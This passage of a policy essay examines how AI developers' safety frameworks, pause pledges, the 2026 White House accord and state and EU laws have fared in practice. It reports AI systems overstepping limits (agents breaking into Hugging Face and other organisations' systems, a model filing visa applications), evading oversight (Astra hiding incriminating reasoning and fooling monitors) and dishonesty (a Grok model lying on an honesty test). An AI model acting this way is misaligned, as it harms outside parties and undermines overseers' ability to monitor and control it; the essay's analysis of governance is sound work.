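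Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a more detailed argument. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. By then, most readers of the old policy would have expected the company to have security that could withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. He argued that other developers would carry on, and the least careful ones would set the pace.

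A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky doubted that it would. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after paying for a large randomized trial, Anthropic could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, a situation Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity." A company that paused because of such evidence could easily appear to be raising a false alarm.

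Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgment. In a passage quoted by Model Republic, he said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because admitting that a model had them could bring the company to a halt. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations avoid data that would embarrass them, and a pause commitment gives a developer a very strong reason to avoid such data.

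### What the critics said

Critics replied that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can cancel it when it becomes inconvenient. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that the company couldn't abandon it when tempted. Another said people had chosen careers based on it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the policy was binding, but said there was little specific evidence of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

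The escape clause supports Karnofsky's claim that the commitment was always conditional. But Anthropic put the promise in its public descriptions of the policy and the exception in a footnote, so people understandably remembered the promise. Many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Some critics also doubted the motive. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Karnofsky, through marriage, stood to become billionaires when the company went public. Their financial interest is a good reason to want someone without shares to assess the argument about competition, but it doesn't refute that argument.

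Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but warmed to it. They reasoned that Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the third option. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. That is a good defense of the new policy, but if they were right, the old commitment had given the public false assurance for almost two and a half years.

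They also argued that if no company can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic should be campaigning much harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic's own reasoning makes this criticism difficult to answer. A defender of the policy replied on LessWrong that publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers were meant to help bring about such regulation.

### Three disputes about what the rules meant

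A company can also keep a rule but interpret it loosely. Model Republic, drawing on work by the Midas Project, describes three cases in which a developer released a model that critics thought should have been held back, or at least checked further, under the developer's own framework.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company rated High in hacking. Critics said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

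The framework's wording gives OpenAI a little support. It lists the misalignment safeguards without making them conditional on long-range autonomy, but the description of the risk next to them does mention it. OpenAI weakened its defense by also saying that it had no robust way to test for that autonomy. Without such a test, it couldn't show that its model lacked the ability, so the cautious reading would have been to apply the safeguards.

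The dispute with Google was over a reasoning mode called Deep Think. An update on February 12, 2026, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which suggests that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If Google did run the extra tests, its main failure was a seven-day delay in disclosure.

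xAI's case is the clearest because the rule contained a number. The framework it published in August 2025 barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. But a coding model often works with little supervision, and its user needs to know whether it really fixed the bug. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

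These three cases show that a framework can fail even when the company neither clearly breaches nor revises it. No independent body could rule on any of the disputes before the model went on sale. Because the cases come from a watchdog that looks for violations, they can't show how often companies follow their rules without dispute.

### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

The best evidence against this view came that summer. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, tests of another unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might be the first to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out, and the next day its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding and said that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

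| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in | Stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or might reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. Paused some training for two weeks. |
| August 7 | Announced the Astra finding and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
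| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to sell. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, as did the parts of the Astra work that already met the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments.

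These measures were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. But the company gave no figure for lost sales. It also hadn't published a release date for Astra, so the length of the delay isn't known, though only 27 days passed between the announcement and the release.

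### The break-in or the framework?

The break-in caused the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the pause from that incident and gives the repair of its training systems as the reason. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also links the pause to a model's escape from its test environment. A company that had just lost control of its agents would probably have done much of this without any framework.

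The framework had more influence on the special treatment of Astra. OpenAI tested for an ability it had defined in advance, couldn't rule it out, and imposed the additional controls, citing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over hacking. Only OpenAI's own tests had revealed the problem, so it could have said nothing. But it was already under scrutiny for the break-in, and a second one involving an even better hacker would have been very damaging. OpenAI cited both developments, along with rapid progress in its research, as reasons for the hold on the large training run, so neither development alone explains that decision.

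It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter. The framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced a list of stricter controls on August 7 and continued any work that met them. This complied with the framework if the list counts as the missing standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

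OpenAI did use the time to make Astra safer, judging by its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

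OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better behaved overall. That may be the right decision, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and declared them sufficient.

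### Anthropic pauses without a pledge

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced a pause. Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An April revision to the company's policy had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

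*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies. Anthropic's shares jumped after the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, but it counts against the argument that investors will always punish a developer for slowing down. A long pause could still cost Anthropic a great deal if customers move to a competitor with a newer model.

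### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a broader view of how the leading developers' policies have changed. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 headings, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could weigh the evidence within an area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and two of the six areas.

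| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several companies in different countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Anthropic still kept the best grade for its framework, because the experts judged the whole document and the other companies' were worse.

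The index has serious limits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and it chose both the headings and the experts. One heading is whether a company endorsed a call the institute organized in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The individual experts' grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

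These problems affect the grades much more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of Anthropic's policy or reading OpenAI's exception for competition. But that finding doesn't show how companies will behave. OpenAI, which the institute had just criticized for weakening its promise to pause, slowed its work on Astra and paused some of its training two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

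### The third and fourth predictions

The third prediction was that companies would loosen their thresholds, or the duties attached to them, as those thresholds began to bind. Anthropic's record fits this prediction well. The company narrowed its security standard just before applying it, and dropped its pause commitment when its leaders thought it might be only two years from reaching thresholds with expensive requirements.

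It also replaced a threshold that its models were already approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but said it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic did keep examining the risk. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground.

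Two cases partly count against the prediction. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could have argued that the evidence was unclear. OpenAI declared Astra Critical under a definition it had written well before, though it hadn't settled what a Critical model required. Both companies could bear the burden of complying, and OpenAI's delay lasted weeks. Anthropic abandoned its commitment when it thought compliance could take years. The burden of keeping a promise therefore seems to matter more than whether a model is near a threshold.

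This judgment rests on a handful of cases at two companies. Nobody appears to have listed every change to every framework and checked whether companies loosen thresholds more often when their models are close to reaching them. Such a list would also have to include changes that made the rules stricter, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

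The fourth prediction was that costly action would follow visible incidents or pressure from someone with outside power. OpenAI's two-week pause fits this almost exactly. The government was also paying close attention, since the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model that June, within days of its release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the Astra delay voluntarily, but OpenAI was still under pressure because the administration could restrict its products.

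ASL-3 fits less well because no public incident or regulator forced Anthropic to activate it, though Anthropic described the cost as reasonable. The company's pause in November 2026 followed criticism from people who could damage its reputation and perhaps its recruitment but had no authority over it. The pause could become a strong counterexample if it lasts long enough to cost the company substantial revenue.

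In the clearest case of a developer accepting a loss on principle, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract earlier in 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is hard to explain as a response to outside enforcement, because the government was pressing the company to drop its restrictions. However, the dispute was about what a customer could do with an existing model, not whether to pause before releasing a more dangerous one.

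## The 2026 White House accord and the laws alongside it

In the disputes over pause commitments, each company judged whether it had kept its own promise. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord. Each company promised, among other things, to bring in an independent auditor, who would do some of that judging.

### Six signatures and four layers

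The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made both the 2023 and the 2024 pledges, did not sign. The accord followed a series of alarming incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models left a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

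The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of it. The more common name is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which Anthropic's chief executive uses in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

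The accord has four layers and originally had no deadlines. The companies and the government agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
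| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31 to review compliance |

Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a chemical company had a management system. The accord's auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls work, which is more useful. But each company decides what its controls are for, so an auditor could approve controls that work as the company intended but don't address a serious danger.

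The accord has no penalty and no enforcer. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." When asked about misuse, Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but none of them is responsible for checking whether a company keeps this promise.

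The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine so little that a favorable report means almost nothing. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but the criticism is right, as Wells Fargo's overly narrow audits showed.

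The signatories disagreed about how much they had accomplished. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards and states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

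### From September to December

The administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action because an Anthropic model still being tested had, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications. By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

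The December meeting made the accord more specific, but it remains voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "nonbinding accord." The first deadlines are for steps that are fairly cheap and easy to announce, such as forming a team, hiring an auditor and publishing a roadmap, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

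The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards for controls are due. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also reports the hiring deadline. The auditor could help the company write better standards, but would then be assessing work it had contributed to, the conflict of interest Desai warned about.

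Anthropic has gone somewhat further than the accord requires. Before signing, it had committed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei reported in November that they had started. They can see how a decision develops, while an auditor who visits once may see only the final paperwork. It isn't yet clear what they can publish if Anthropic objects.

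### Laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have made some voluntary practices compulsory. The laws apply mainly to the largest developers and most capable models. The table summarizes their main requirements.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
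| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Write a framework, assess severe risks before release, usually with outside evaluators, and send the results to regulators |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
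| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code is technically voluntary. It gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes the fines. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to obey the act and show its compliance another way.

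SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, who can revise it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore prohibits a developer from ignoring its framework but allows it to weaken the framework openly. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment through an open revision.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this approach. Governments that act too early can lock in useless rules, and those that act too late can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. It lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some means of checking their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted a similar approach.

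Model Republic argues that there is little checking, since the laws leave both the rules and the verification to the companies. That is closer to the truth for California. The state receives incident reports and protects whistleblowers, which gives it some independent information, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Ziosi's report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

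There is little enforcement to judge so far. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case, though the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex seemed like a natural first case. No company is publicly known to have paid a fine under any of the three laws.

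### A $1 million fine against a month's delay

Suppose a developer's framework requires another month of testing before releasing a model. The developer is likely to wait if C < p(S + R), that is, if waiting costs less than the fine and other losses it would expect from breaking the rule.

C can be estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which Model Republic puts at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1.67 billion a month. A one-month delay would cost the company only part of that, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. If the new model would have raised that month's revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $167 million. The 10% is an assumption, and the cost would be higher if the company permanently lost customers to a rival.

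SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so C is 167 times S. The fine alone would not make waiting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to catch the company. It would do so only if the new model added less than 0.06% to a month's revenue.

The European fine is much larger. If the company's worldwide turnover for the year were $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million.

| Maximum fine | Chance of punishment at which it equals a $167 million delay |
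|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | Never |
| RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | Never |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover: $600 million | 28% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the true figure for the EU is probably higher than 28%. Prosecutors in California might count one episode as several violations, but they would need to find 167 for the penalties to match the assumed cost of the delay. A month's delay probably costs more now because revenue has grown. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

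SB 53 therefore has to work mainly through R, the losses that follow when people learn that a company broke the law. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in early 2026, so they would lose $730 million if a publicized violation lowered that valuation by a tenth of a percent. At a 30% chance of discovery, the expected loss would be $219 million, more than the cost of a $167 million delay. But R would probably be much smaller if the skipped test harmed no customers or investors. A modest fine can still be useful if customers and employees learn something new from the investigation behind it.

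### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic supported SB 53, and many people expected it to use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Instead it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Model Republic describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic was then legally required to follow the vaguer framework but could drop the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy at will.

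When Anthropic released the compliance document in December 2025, it said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company considered best practice, even where this differed from the law or went beyond it. This division is reasonable, because a company may want to try an ambitious rule without breaking the law each time the rule proves unworkable.

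A company found to have broken a safety law risks more than the $1 million fine, because the finding can help people who sue it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely mainly on a computer fraud law, but they also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep any legally binding document short and flexible.

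So a law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises can encourage them to promise less. But there is little evidence that this has weakened any company's safety practices. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months after publishing the compliance document, but it gave other reasons. Before SB 53, no California law required the company to follow either document. Even a weak legal minimum is an improvement on that, as long as the public doesn't mistake it for the stronger policy.

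Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework must contain. For example, if every developer had to name the safeguards it would apply at each level of risk, no developer could gain much legal protection by leaving them out.

### Export controls without published rules

Federal action has been far more forceful than any of these laws. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reported that participation was voluntary. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

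Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the government created a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaimed any intention to require licenses.

If the two models brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue and their customers didn't switch to its older models, the 19-day withdrawal cost the company roughly $100 million at its early-2026 revenue rate. That is about a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine. The government has enough power to change what a developer does.

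But that power doesn't necessarily make companies keep their safety promises. The Federal Reserve gave Wells Fargo written conditions for lifting its growth cap, so the bank knew what it had to do. AI developers have much less guidance. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government was withholding its rules for advanced models, which annoyed smaller developers. The Information reported that the government was still refusing in November to release information about the rules.

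A company that doesn't know the standard can't be sure that following its own framework will protect it, and may decide it is safer to stay on good terms with officials. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats developers equally. That matters especially for Anthropic, which was already in conflict with the administration over military use of its models. There can be good reasons to keep parts of a test secret, since a detailed description of how a model might help build a weapon is itself dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to who decides, how a company can appeal, or what it must do to get its model back.

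### A standards body and the bills in Congress

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises it.

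By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The body does not appear to have opened as of early December. Elon Musk suggested instead that the leading American companies and several Chinese ones test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a reason to look for them, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them. No company will want to give a competitor early access to its best product.

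A voluntary club would lack FINRA's power over its members. FINRA can discipline a broker because the broker can't leave and carry on as before. Nuclear peer inspection similarly depended on a regulator that could shut down a plant. Without legal backing, an AI standards body could publish a bad result but couldn't stop a release, and a developer that expected to fail could decline to take part.

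Several members of Congress want to provide that backing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. The same week, OpenAI proposed a framework that would write recent state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). By December there were three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

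| Proposal | Main feature | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Outside evaluators embedded in developers' work, in the version OpenAI backed in September | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model harms third parties in unintended ways | Still a discussion draft, with most measures starting after 18 months |

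Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a strong law more likely, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Trump opposed federal legislation when the accord was signed. In March, according to Model Republic, the White House had recommended that Congress override state AI laws but had proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress had followed that advice, it could have overridden SB 53 and left only the companies' promises.

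Amodei wants legislation to include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. It is encouraging that a developer is asking for rules that would constrain it. But a large company can afford compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival, so lawmakers shouldn't treat its proposal as neutral advice.

### Who should write the standards

The best argument for letting companies write their own standards is that nobody else knows enough yet. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the right ones. If a legislature had fixed a list of required tests in 2023, companies would probably still have to run many that are now useless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post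 for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a step toward a self-regulatory standard, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

Outside auditors have the same difficulty. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An independent audit based on outdated tests could be less accurate than a company's own assessment yet give the public more confidence.

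The argument for independent standards is that companies write rules they can meet. Model Republic notes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the document requires so little. Responsible Care's audits had the same problem, and hiring auditors, the accord's main innovation, doesn't solve it.

Private bodies can also set independent standards. American companies follow accounting rules written by a private board of experts under a federal regulator's supervision, and the board can revise them without waiting for a new law. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could produce better methods, but developers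 might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to check the results closely.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for the government. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards, like the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and independent examiners would work inside companies. The analogy is imperfect because scientists usually know which germ is in a laboratory, whereas developers keep discovering new abilities in models they have already built. Six months is also very little time to settle questions the companies have worked on for three years.

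Flexibility seems most valuable in choosing tests and safeguards, because companies know the most about them and the science is changing. Flexibility is much harder to justify in deciding whether a company has passed a test or may lower its own threshold. Those decisions also need technical knowledge, but the company has the most to gain from a favorable answer. A sensible division would let developers propose methods but require an outsider's approval before they weaken a rule that is about to constrain them. Someone would still need the power to act on the outsider's judgment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," such as a requirement to fix what they find.

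### Too early for the fifth prediction

The fifth prediction was that gains would fade when scrutiny ends. The accord can't test this yet, because scrutiny of AI developers is probably more intense than ever. The companies signed after months of incidents, a task force is watching them, and Congress is preparing bills. If all six hire auditors by December 31, that will show only that they act under scrutiny.

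The earlier pledges provide weak evidence. The number of companies with safety frameworks apparently stopped growing soon after the Paris summit, which suggests that the pressure on the remaining signatories weakened. But the companies that had published frameworks didn't withdraw them, and several revised them. Keeping a document online costs almost nothing, so we can infer little from this about whether companies would maintain expensive practices.

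Better evidence should come in 2027 and 2028. It should show whether companies renew an auditor's contract after a critical report or switch to a friendlier auditor, whether their board committees keep meeting after the first review, and whether embedded evaluators keep their access when a launch is running late. Outsiders will need to know the terms of the audits to follow any of this, and the accord doesn't oblige the companies to publish those terms.
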